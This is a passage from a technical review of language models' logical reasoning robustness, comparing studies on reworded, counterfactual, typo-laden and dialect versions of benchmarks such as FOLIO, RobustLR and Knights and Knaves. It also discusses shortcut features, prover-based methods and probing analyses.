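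Each pair of versions comes from the same problem, so the two accuracies set a minimum and maximum for the share of problems a model solved in both versions. For Qwen3-4B after training, that share is between 64% and 72%. For Gemma-3-4B, it is between 27.6% and 29%, even though the model scored 98.6% on versions where the answer should change.

The test has 500 base problems and 1,000 withdrawals, but Park and colleagues produced them from only 24 FOLIO problems by renaming people, shuffling premises and negating conclusions. They made the 250 base problems for training from another 82. A model that misunderstands one of the 24 original problems could fail dozens of test cases for the same reason, so small differences between models mean very little. The large gains from training are harder to dismiss, since they appear in all five models.

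More importantly, the models were trained on withdrawals, so the experiment measures how well a model learns to handle a kind of change it has practised. We can't infer from it how a model trained on ordinary FOLIO problems would respond. Such a model might be better than the original at recognising which premises matter, or it might have learned to answer so automatically that it ignored the withdrawal. Training another set of models on the same problems without withdrawals would have shown which.

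### How much of the survey's claim the evidence supports

Liu and colleagues claimed that models fine-tuned on datasets like FOLIO excel in controlled settings but struggle with adversarial perturbations and equivalent rephrasings. The evidence varies considerably by dataset and kind of change.

The claim is largely right for generated datasets. RobustLR, the experiments with duplicated and moved premises, and the Knights and Knaves study all tested models on changed problems with known answers. In each, models with excellent scores on familiar problems did much worse on some changed ones. The evidence is strongest for edits that change the answer. Equivalent rewrites caused less trouble in RobustLR, with contrapositives the main exception, though moving facts around did affect Llama-3.1-8B. The models were small or old, and most of them had to answer without any reasoning, so this evidence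 doesn't support extending the claim to current reasoning models.

Liu and colleagues cite some of this evidence elsewhere in their survey. In a paragraph on inductive reasoning, they cite a 2024 paper by Sullivan as showing that language models fail to learn fundamental logical principles even after fine-tuning. That paper would have been a more relevant citation for their claim than the one that introduced FOLIO.

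The claim has very little direct support on FOLIO. GPT-4's score of 80.7% justifies the word "excel" better than the first fine-tuned models' scores did, but neither that study nor the comparison of notations changed the problems. The withdrawal experiment did change them, but its models were trained on that change. The only remaining test is in the original FOLIO paper, where shuffling the premises barely changed the total scores.

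Models trained on FOLIO may not be robust. The generated datasets give some reason to expect trouble, especially with "and", "or" and "not". But the size of the problem could be quite different for FOLIO, because its 1,001 varied problems give a model fewer chances to learn the patterns a generating program produces than 100,000 templated ones do.

Work on training with reordered data may also include relevant tests. One candidate is *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, which *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) cites. *LOGICPO* (2025) takes FOLIO-trained models that translate English into logic and tests them on another dataset. Studies of this kind address a different question, because a new dataset changes the wording, length, subject and logic at once.

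A direct test would fine-tune a model on FOLIO's training problems, then give both that model and the original the same pairs of published and changed problems. The original model matters because a fine-tuned model said to "struggle" with changed problems could be either better or worse at them than it was before fine-tuning. Suppose the original model scores 67% on the published problems and 60% on reworded ones, while the fine-tuned model scores 81% and 70%. Fine-tuning has widened the gap from 7 points to 11, but it has also raised the score on reworded problems by 10 points, so the fine-tuned model is still the better choice. If it scored 55% on the reworded problems instead, fine-tuning would have made it worse at the task it was supposed to learn.

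Most of the material for such a test already exists. The corrected validation set supplies reliable original problems, and the LGMT software can produce equivalent versions of them. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) provides a method for making small edits to the premises of FOLIO and ProofWriter problems and checking whether a model updates only the answers that should change. These edits include adding irrelevant facts, which does not change the answer, and removing a premise that the conclusion needs, which changes the answer to Uncertain.

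The 81 FOLIO problems with counterfactual premises could show whether a fine-tuned model relies on common sense. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) explains that they all come from problems whose premises GPT-4 judged true and whose answers matched its judgement of the conclusion. A model could therefore do well on the originals by using common knowledge, and the rewritten versions remove that help. However, the selection appears to cover both FOLIO's training and validation sets, so a model fine-tuned on the full training set has probably seen some of the originals with their answers. Unless a tester first removes the stories behind these problems from the training data, a drop on the rewritten versions could reflect memorisation of the originals rather than reliance on common sense.

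## How models without logic fine-tuning perform when problems change

Most of the fine-tuned models that failed on changed problems also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so their failures could come from the fine-tuning, the lack of reasoning, or both. General-purpose models help to separate these causes because a tester can have the same model answer immediately, reason first, or translate the problem for a theorem prover. Developers rarely publish these models' training data, which may well include logic puzzles and even some benchmark problems. But nobody fine-tuned the models on a logic dataset for these experiments, so if they also fail when the wording changes, such fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

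### Immediate answers

In October 2026, Jiang and Zhai tested six models on their questions about who is in front of whom in a line. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini ran at the "minimal" setting, where they produced no reasoning, and the two Qwen models had reasoning switched off. Each model got 200 pairs of problems at each of nine lengths, from 4 people to 1,024. Half of the right answers are "yes", so guessing scores about 50%. The last two columns are for the same lines of people, described with "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind".

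| Model | Front/behind, original | Front/behind, reworded | Front/behind, both right | Left/right, original | Left/right, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% | 70.9% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 59.9% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 80.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% | 70.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% | 86.2% | 83.3% |
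| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 64.2% | 66.1% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original problems fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when left/right replaced the other direction words and nothing else changed. It answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right originals, although "yes" was right for only half of them. Rewording the problems lowered accuracy with the other direction words but raised it with left/right, for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. With left/right, GPT-4.1 did better on the reworded problems than on the originals at every length from eight people up. Qwen3.5-27B did better with left/right and moved from third place to first on the original problems, so someone who tested only one pair of words could easily pick the wrong model.

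Jiang and Zhai tested the Qwen models on 31 vocabularies. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 87.2% on comparisons such as "older than", but 79.6% on positions in a line. Unfamiliar words aren't always a problem, because it scored 87.1% when one person was "more zorbic than" another. But it scored only 54.6% on reworded problems with the invented directions "vorpward of" and "morpward of", even though the prompt explained that each was the reverse of the other. Perhaps "more... than" already shows how a new word behaves, while the model has to learn an invented direction from the prompt.

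When premises are both shuffled and reworded, the rewording causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Shuffling the premises changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Rewording every premise lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. Mixing two phrasings can't be the only cause, since both models did worst when every premise used "behind". The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in Ariyani and colleagues' experiments was much more sensitive to order, but it was a smaller model working on a different task.

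Other changes had smaller effects on the stronger models. When Jiang and Zhai added one premise about unrelated people for each relevant premise, the share of problems where GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to both versions fell from 93.2% to 89.6%. Phrasing the reworded premises as negations ("Amy is not behind Bob") lowered this share from 92.9% to 90.0% for GPT-5, but from 75.2% to 60.2% for Qwen3.5-27B.

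Models without logic fine-tuning can also exploit shortcuts. An early version of the program listed everyone's names in the same order as the line, which gave away the answer. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with that list and 77.3% with the names shuffled. Nobody had trained it on these problems, so it must have picked up the cue from the prompt alone.

### What the ordering questions can't show

Every question in this study is about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one premise. If Amy is at one end and a premise puts her in front of Bob, she must be at the front. A model could answer from that premise alone. When it fails on a line of 1,024 people, it may have lost track of a long inference or failed to find one premise among 1,023.

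(The sample prompt printed in the paper has one comparison the wrong way round, which leaves its answer open. This is probably a misprint. GPT-4.1 solved all 200 reworded problems with 16 people, which it could hardly have done if such errors were common in the data.)

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to the deductive reasoning task. A program generated facts and rules of the form "If a and b, then c", with made-up words in place of the letters, and asked whether a statement followed from them. In half of the problems, the statement didn't follow because the program had broken the chain of rules at one point. The reworded version changed each rule to "c holds whenever a and b hold" and kept the order the same. Jiang and Zhai gave these problems to the same six models and to the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, again without reasoning.

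| Share of pairs with both answers right | 4 rules | 8 rules | 32 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 69.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 58.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5% | 50.5% | 32.0% |

With 32 rules, all eight models were within four points of guessing on the original wording. In Song and colleagues' terms this is poor performance, and rewording can't lower accuracy much when a model is already guessing. With four rules, most of the models could do the task, but GPT-5 still got exactly one version right in 12.5% of the pairs. Some of that may be random variation, which the experiment didn't measure because each prompt was sent only once. The changes again barely showed in average accuracy. Over all lengths, it differed by less than two points between the two phrasings for every model, although 18% to 32% of the pairs had one right answer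 and one wrong.

### Typos, paraphrases and dialect

Real users make typing mistakes and write in different varieties of English more often than they swap "in front of" for "behind" throughout a problem. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made changes of this kind to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 at minimal effort, and several Llama and Qwen models. Paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered Claude's average score by at most 0.4 points and GPT-5's by up to 5.7. Typos lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, which is fairly mild given that each word had a 50% chance of being picked for a typo.

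These drops are averages over six benchmarks, of which only LogiQA tests logic. Romanou and colleagues report separately that whether a model answered a LogiQA question correctly depended more on the question than on which version of it the model saw. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the version mattered more. LogiQA therefore looks relatively stable, but a benchmark also looks stable in this analysis if models get many of its questions wrong in every version.

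Some of the changes could also break a formal logic problem. One deletes common words, and the garage rule would make little sense without its "or". Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with the riskiest changes, and it found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. The failures included damaged phrases such as "greater than", which a question's logic depends on.

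*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tests logic more directly, using 362 problems from FOLIO and LogicBench, each written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). When answering immediately, all eight models did worse on the AAVE versions, by an average of 4.0 points. GPT-5.5 fell from 68.0% to 66.3%, and the smaller GPT-5.5 mini fell from 66.9% to 59.9%.

Yang tested the differences for statistical significance only across all tasks combined, including mathematics, programming and planning. GPT-5.5's drop amounts to about six logic problems, so it means little on its own. All eight models moved in the same direction, which is better evidence. Some problems may not have kept their meaning, however. Yang checked for this by computing how similar two versions of a text were, but used other collections of text, and a similarity score could easily miss the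 loss of a single "not".

In these studies, models that weren't fine-tuned on logic datasets also changed their answers when the wording changed, sometimes in a large share of cases, so such fine-tuning can't be the only cause of brittleness. The results don't show that fine-tuning is harmless, because none of the studies compared a model with a version of itself fine-tuned on FOLIO.

### Reasoning before answering

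Letting a model reason before it answers makes a large difference to how it performs on the ordering problems. Jiang and Zhai ran GPT-5.4 at four effort levels, which control how much it reasons first. They used the same problems at every level, with 200 pairs at each length.

| Effort | Up to 1,024 people, original | Reworded | Same answer to both | 2,048 people, original | Reworded | Same answer to both |
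|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

On problems with up to 1,024 people, even low effort removed most of the errors, and medium and high effort removed almost all of them. OpenAI's o3-mini was similarly accurate on Ariyani and colleagues' short problems. However, GPT-5.4 still needed more reasoning to get nearly the same score on reworded problems. At high effort, it used an average of 2,052 reasoning tokens on the original problems and 3,455 on the reworded ones.

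The results are very different at 2,048 people. With high effort, GPT-5.4 got 94.0% of the original problems right but only 65.0% of the reworded ones, and it got both versions right in about 63% of the pairs. None of its answers were cut off, so it hadn't run out of room. The low-effort row is another example of why agreement can mislead. The model gave the same answer to both versions 82.5% of the time, but its accuracy on the reworded problems was close to guessing, so it must often have given the same wrong answer twice.

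The 65.0% score at 2,048 people can't be attributed to length alone, because the rewording also changed. Up to 1,024 people, the reworded premises all described one stretch at the back of the line. At 2,048, the program chose the phrasing of each premise at random, so the two phrasings were mixed throughout. This mixing seems to make the problems harder. When Jiang and Zhai spread the reworded premises along the shorter lines, GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning fell from 82.6% to 74.9%. Accuracy was also lower with the spread-out rewording in 43 of 50 combinations of model and vocabulary. But they don't give this comparison for GPT-5.4 at higher effort levels. Its near-perfect scores at medium and high effort therefore come from the easier kind of rewording, and it is unknown how much of the failure at 2,048 would also appear at, say, 512 if the phrasings were mixed there too.

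The original problems don't have this complication because they contain no reworded premises. At high effort, accuracy on them falls from 99.9% to 94.0%. This is better evidence that length limits performance, though the drop is quite small for a text with 2,047 premises.

Reasoning helped much less with typos and dialect. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a chain of thought on questions with typos, deleted words and extra spaces. These changes lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points without a chain of thought and by 2.4 points with one. The comparison again combines all six benchmarks and leaves out questions where a program couldn't extract an answer.

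On Yang's logic problems, a chain of thought raised GPT-5.5's score in standard English from 68.0% to 80.4%, but it still scored only 76.8% in the other dialect. GPT-5.5 mini, also reasoning first, fell from 77.1% in standard English to 69.9% in the dialect. Two of the eight models, Llama 8B and Gemma 27B, did no worse in the dialect when they reasoned first. Averaged over all eight, reasoning barely changed the gap, which was 4.0 points without it and 3.8 with it.

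One possible explanation is that reasoning corrects mistakes in inference but not mistakes in reading. A model can handle rewording by writing "Bob is behind Amy, so Amy is in front of Bob", but if it misreads a premise at the start, it will reason carefully from the wrong premise. Consistent with this, Romanou and colleagues found that their changes also lowered the quality of Claude's written reasoning, as judged by GPT-5. But the difference may simply reflect how close the models were to a perfect score. GPT-5.4 was right almost every time on the shorter lines, which left no room for a gap, while no model in Yang's study scored much above 80% on the logic problems. FOLIO's wrong labels probably account for some of the answers marked incorrect.

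### Handing the deduction to a prover

If models fail because they make errors in deduction, using a theorem prover should help. In autoformalisation, a model only translates the problem into formal logic, and the prover works out the answer. Irrelevant details and common-sense beliefs don't affect the prover's deductions, but the model can still mistranslate the problem. Hoppe and colleagues compared this method with direct answers and chain-of-thought reasoning, using GPT-4o-mini and six open models from the Gemma-2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families.

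All three methods did about equally well on the original LogicBench questions. Adding irrelevant sentences left the two methods without a prover at 73% to 74% on average, but lowered autoformalisation's score by 4 to 11 points. Facts from Wikipedia did little harm compared with sentences that looked like premises, such as "All dresses are clothes", and statements that are true by definition, such as "True is not false". When translating the text into formal logic, a model tends to include everything that looks like logic, even irrelevant sentences it could ignore if it were answering in English.

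The irrelevant sentences mostly exposed a weakness in writing formulas. Many of the translations were unusable because the notation in the prompt had no symbol for "true", so models invented one that the program couldn't read. Both Mistral models and the smaller Gemma wrote readable formulas for between 4% and 37% of the problems with irrelevant sentences. Hoppe and colleagues assigned a random answer when a formula was unreadable, which pulls the score towards 50%. Among the problems with readable formulas, autoformalisation was usually more accurate than the other two methods, although those problems may have been easier.

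Sending the error messages back to the models helped them correct some of their syntax. Their accuracy didn't consistently rise, probably because the repaired formulas could be parsed but were still wrong. Notation also affected accuracy, though no single notation was best for every model. With counterfactual premises, GPT-4o-mini lost 20 points when it wrote standard first-order logic and 12 when it wrote TPTP, a plain-text notation made for theorem provers.

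Counterfactual premises such as "all men are immortal" lowered the average accuracy of every method by 12 to 13 points. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't override what they already knew, or had memorised the answers. They found no increase in unreadable formulas with autoformalisation, so the extra errors must be in the meaning of the translations, perhaps in the added "not".

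But "no" is the right answer to 340 of the 520 original questions and only half of the 160 counterfactual ones, and this difference could account for much of the drop. A model that always answered "no" would score 65% on the originals and 50% on the counterfactual questions. That 15-point drop is larger than the one the models actually showed, and the strange premises would have played no part in it. The tested models didn't always answer "no", so some of their drop may well be due to the premises. To find out how much, a tester would have to compare each counterfactual question with its own original and keep the answers balanced in both sets.

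Bansal and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on Wu and colleagues' 81 noun-swapped FOLIO problems and on the originals. Each model produced ten responses per problem, and the most common answer counted. In tests that used a prover, an answer counted only if the prover could read the model's formulas. The table gives accuracy on the original problems and then on the noun-swapped (counterfactual) ones.

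| Model | Immediate answer | Chain of thought | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 85.2% → 44.4% | 87.7% → 61.7% | 60.5% → 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0% → 65.4% | 87.7% → 86.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% → 48.1% | 92.6% → 72.8% | 60.5% → 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% → 72.8% | 92.6% → 90.1% | 69.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.6% → 81.5% | 88.9% → 90.1% | 70.4% → 74.1% |

When the models answered immediately, every model was less accurate on the counterfactual problems than on the originals, by 11 to 41 points. With a prover, no model's accuracy changed by more than 5 points (four problems) and none of the differences was statistically significant, so by that measure the prover made the models robust. But a chain of thought was more accurate than the prover for all five models on both sets of problems, so it would be the better choice for someone who needs right answers,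 even though it was less stable. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma, chain-of-thought accuracy also changed little, by at most 2.5 points.

The high scores for immediate answers on the original problems are also misleading, because the models could often have answered from common knowledge alone. On the full FOLIO validation set, the same five models scored between 33% and 66% with immediate answers. Replacing the nouns removed the help from common knowledge, which the models would not have had on many other problems.

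Bansal and colleagues also had the models reason about each premise before translating it. On the full validation set, this raised accuracy with the prover for all five models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 58.3% to 68.1%. All five still scored lower than they did with chain of thought, with which Llama-3.1-8B reached 70.6%.

Counterfactual premises hurt autoformalisation in one study and hardly affected it in the other. The studies differed in their balance of answers, and also in what the changes required of the model translating the text into logic. Replacing "the safety form" with "the moon" changes one name in the formula but keeps its shape. If a rule gains a "not", the model has to put a ¬ in the right place, and a mistake there can reverse the answer. Using a prover keeps absurd subject matter from affecting the deduction, but it doesn't correct a logical word the model has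 misread.

### The newest models

None of these five studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are among the strongest public models of December 2026.

| Study | Published | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hoppe and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-2, Mistral, Llama 3.1 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 2025 | Mistral 0.3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 |
| Yang | August 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 mini, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 |
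| Romanou and colleagues | October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 at minimal effort, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Qwen3 |
| Jiang and Zhai | October 2026 | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 at minimal effort, Qwen3.5; GPT-5.4 for the effort comparison |

Recent studies may test older models, or newer models with their reasoning turned down. The 2025 results on provers are probably the most dated, because they depend on how well a model translates text into formulas, which newer models can do better. In Brunello and colleagues' test on corrected FOLIO problems, Gemma 4 31B translated 74.2% of the texts correctly, compared with 61.5% for GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model in Hoppe and colleagues' study. A model that translates better can still misread a reworded premise, and the prover won't detect the error.

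Among the models that reasoned before answering, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are probably the closest to current ones, but every change in their tests kept the right answer the same. Neither study reports how these two models respond when a small edit changes the right answer, which is where the fine-tuned models in RobustLR did worst. A tester could find out by giving a current model the corrected FOLIO problems in several wordings, adding versions with a swapped connective, and sending each prompt several times.

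## Finding out why accuracy falls

A drop in accuracy after a change may have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. More varied training data may help a model that relies on the number of rules in a problem, but it won't do much for one that misreads "behind". To find the cause, an experimenter has to vary one factor and hold the others constant.

### Counting rules instead of following them

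*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses problems with almost no language. A fact might be "Alice is smart", and a rule might be "if smart and cautious, sad". No rule contains "or" or "not", the adjectives are arbitrary, and no problem takes more than six steps. The model has to decide whether one more adjective follows from the facts and rules, and anything that doesn't follow counts as False.

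They generated 560,000 problems with rule priority, which starts from random facts and rules, and another 560,000 with label priority, which starts from the answers. (Ariyani and colleagues later borrowed both methods.) Either method can produce any problem of this kind, so a model that had learned to deduce should do well on both. These are the scores of BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning:

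| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule priority | Rule priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule priority | Label priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label priority | Label priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label priority | Rule priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
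| Both | Label priority with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

BERT is large enough for the task, but training didn't find parameters that solve it. Zhang and colleagues showed that such parameters exist by choosing them by hand. In their construction, the first layer sorts the text into facts and rules. Each later layer applies every rule whose conditions the model has already proved, and the last one also checks whether the queried adjective is among the results. A BERT with n layers can therefore solve any problem of up to n − 2 steps, and the 12-layer version solved every problem of up to ten steps.

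The model instead learned statistical features, which are countable properties that correlate with the right answer without determining it. An extra rule can make new conclusions provable but can never undo a proof, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable conclusions, even in a dataset built without mistakes. Among the rule-priority problems, the answer was True for 92.7% of those with 80 rules and 49.9% of those with 38. More facts also make True more likely, while rules with more conditions make it less likely because they apply less often.

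To check that BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set in which about half of the answers were True for every rule count up to 80. On six-step problems, the accuracy of the model trained on ordinary rule-priority data fell from 95.5% on the ordinary set to 88.3% on the balanced one. They write that only reliance on the rule count can explain this drop, but that is slightly too strong. A model trained on balanced data also did worse on the balanced problems than on the ordinary ones (94.4% against 97.0%), so the balanced problems are probably a little harder, which would account for less than half of the drop.

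Balanced training also raised six-step accuracy on label priority from 57.3% to 68.1%. A model trained on label priority reached 99.0%, so removing this one feature recovered about a quarter of the loss. The rest of the loss could come from other features or from something else.

Removing many features at once requires generating many more problems than are kept. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers are True. The share is 97.5% if the average rule length also falls in a certain narrow range, and 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. Of 1,000 problems of that last kind, nine have the answer False. An experimenter who wants equal numbers of True and False answers can keep only nine of the others, for a total of 18. The program therefore has to generate about 56 problems for each one kept, just to balance this one combination of features.

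Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, avoided this problem by editing problems instead of discarding them. They removed rules or facts from a provable problem until the conclusion no longer followed, then added others to keep the counts nearly the same. They also turned unprovable problems into provable ones. With these pairs of original and edited problems in the training data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.28 to 0.02.

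They then trained small eight-layer models on rule priority and tested them on label priority. On problems no larger or deeper than the training ones, the pairs raised the accuracy of immediate answers by about 7 points if the models had also practised writing out the steps. The pairs made no clear difference for models trained on answers alone, so removing a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to deduce the answer instead.

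In a much simpler case, the list of names in Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems revealed the answers. After fine-tuning on problems with that list, Qwen3.5-9B got at least 99% right with up to 2,048 people. When the researchers shuffled the list without changing the logic, the model scored 62.3% on the original wording, about five points more than before fine-tuning. Such a cue is stronger than an ordinary statistical feature, but researchers can test for both in the same way.

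### A balanced dataset that left a gap

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether statistical features could explain all of models' failures on RobustLR. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on problems with only True and False answers, in equal numbers for every set of premises, so counting the rules couldn't help the model predict the answer. The model still scored 0.83 on the small edits and 0.86 on the equivalent rewrites, roughly 15 points below its near-perfect score on familiar problems. They concluded that statistical features are only part of the cause.

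That conclusion is reasonable, but the control rules out less than they suggest. It removes only cues found in the premises by themselves, so a model could still compare the premises with the conclusion. For example, it might answer True whenever the conclusion matches the end of a rule, including any "not". In Vompa and Tammet's original data, the number of times the queried word appeared had a correlation of 0.43 with the answer, compared with 0.28 for the number of rules.

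Dropping the Uncertain answer also changed the task. The remaining "and" edits all state both conditions, so a model that read "and" as "or" would still get them all right. RoBERTa's errors on them must therefore have another cause. On the "not" edits, its score rose from 0.37 to 0.90 when Uncertain was dropped. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among three, but such a large rise suggests that the main difficulty was recognising when nothing follows from the premises.

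The wording of the conclusion can also contain a cue. Chen and colleagues asked a model to guess without the premises in FOLIO, but this test misses any pattern that a model could learn only from the dataset itself. Training a model on the conclusions alone is a stricter check. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes this check on SNLI, a dataset of everyday sentence pairs with three equally common labels. A small model got 61.6% right from the second sentence alone, compared with 89.4% from both.

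### Memory and skill in the same model

Although memorisation can explain why a model solves a training puzzle and fails when one statement changes, it can't explain why the models that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on Knights and Knaves also got better at new puzzles. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. Guessing would solve one in 256, and about 10²⁴ different puzzles of this size exist, so the model must have learned something general.

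To see how fine-tuning had changed Llama3-8B internally, Xie and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's internal activity. They used it to separate 200 correct statements about puzzles from 200 incorrect ones. In models fine-tuned only on final answers, the probe separated them almost perfectly at around the 14th or 15th layer, and much better than in the model before fine-tuning. For puzzles with more people, the probe became accurate only in later layers, as we would expect if those puzzles took more computation.

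The near-perfect score was measured on the same 400 statements used to fit the probe, and a probe with thousands of the model's internal numbers to work with can fit 400 examples without finding anything general. The improvement over the original model is better evidence. Even so, a probe only shows that the information is present in the model, which may not use it to answer.

Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong solutions, made by flipping the role of at least one person in each puzzle. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles, which can't be due to memorization because every solution it saw was wrong. They suggest that it learned from the roles that were still right. But if every number of flips from one to all is equally likely, more than half of the roles are wrong on average (three out of five in a five-person puzzle), so some of the gain may have come from learning how to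 set out an answer. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, didn't improve when trained only on wrong solutions, but it did when at least half of the solutions were right.

A model can both memorize and reason because training reinforces anything that makes the right answer more likely. For one puzzle, the model may rely on a distinctive name, and for another, on a general connection between what people say and whether they are liars. Xie and colleagues took three-person puzzles that a model had solved and tried to predict which ones it would still solve after a small change. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier that used Llama3-8B's internal activity scored 0.70, and one that used only the text scored 0.63. So the two groups of puzzles differ, though the difference might just be difficulty.

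### Conclusions that sound true

People also find it hard to set aside what they know when a premise contradicts it, and they often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this the content effect. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 language models and found that most did better when the logically correct answer was also the intuitive one.

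Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the mechanism with 1,280 syllogisms. One is "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats", which is valid as long as canines exist. Qwen2.5-32B judged whether each argument was valid:

| Argument | Conclusion in reality | Immediate answer | Chain of thought |
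|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100.0% |

They measure the content effect as the average advantage when logic and fact agree. For immediate answers this is

((100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)) / 2 = 34.8 points

and with a chain of thought it is about 9.5.

They then compared the model's internal activity when it judged arguments valid and when it judged them invalid. The average difference gives a direction, a pattern of activity that can be added or subtracted. They found a similar direction, the truth direction, for judging single statements true or false. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models they examined most closely. The validity direction had a similarity of at most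 0.13 with the directions for two other kinds of yes-or-no judgement. When they added or subtracted the truth direction while a model was judging an argument, the model often reversed its verdict on validity. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the activity themselves.

But the overlap can't be the whole explanation. It was about as large with a chain of thought, when the bias mostly disappeared. Shifting Qwen2.5-32B's activity away from judgements of plausibility cut the content effect from 34.8 to 7.2 points, yet accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The intervention mostly spread the errors more evenly across the four kinds of argument. (For Qwen3-14B, Bertolazzi and colleagues report a rise from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the second figure is identical to that model's chain-of-thought score and may be a copying error.)

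Other interventions look promising. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports better accuracy and less bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains small networks to turn a model's activity for "All flowers need water" into its activity for "All X need Y".

Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias comes from training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises. If so, plausibility is itself a statistical feature that the model learned from general text before any fine-tuning on logic.

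Xie and colleagues' models may have failed when knights lied because they already associated knights with honesty, or because they had trained repeatedly on puzzles in which knights tell the truth. Testing with made-up roles would separate these explanations. If a model trained on truthful "zorbs" and lying "blivs" also failed when the definitions were swapped, the fine-tuning would be the cause, since the model would have had no earlier association between those words and honesty.

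### Misreading, failing to infer and saying "yes"

A model can fail by misreading the premises or by reasoning incorrectly from them. Suppose the garage rule now requires both a permit and a pass, and the model still concludes that Dana has signed. To find out which happened, a tester can ask the model who may use the garage. If it replies "anyone with a permit", it has misread the rule. If it states the rule correctly but still concludes that Dana has signed, it has made a reasoning error.

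Jiang and Zhai found a further possibility when they looked inside Qwen3.5-9B. On short lines of people, a probe could recover the right answer almost perfectly for familiar relations, although the model said "yes" nearly every time. They split its preference for "yes" into a constant lean and a part that depends on the right answer. For "in front of" and "behind", the lean was 1.58 and the other part was 0.63. If the two simply add up, the preference for "yes" is

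1.58 + 0.63 = 2.21 when "yes" is right
1.58 − 0.63 = 0.95 when "no" is right

Both are above zero, so the model answers "yes" to a typical problem either way. Jiang and Zhai also trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and reinforces the better ones. The lean was then 1.37 and the other part 3.60. Adding the other part to the lean gives 4.97, and subtracting it gives −2.23. The model could now answer "no" because the other part had grown larger than the lean, which had barely weakened.

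GPT-4.1's tendency to say "yes" to questions about left and right looks like similar behavior, but the probes covered only open models, so they can't show whether the cause is the same.

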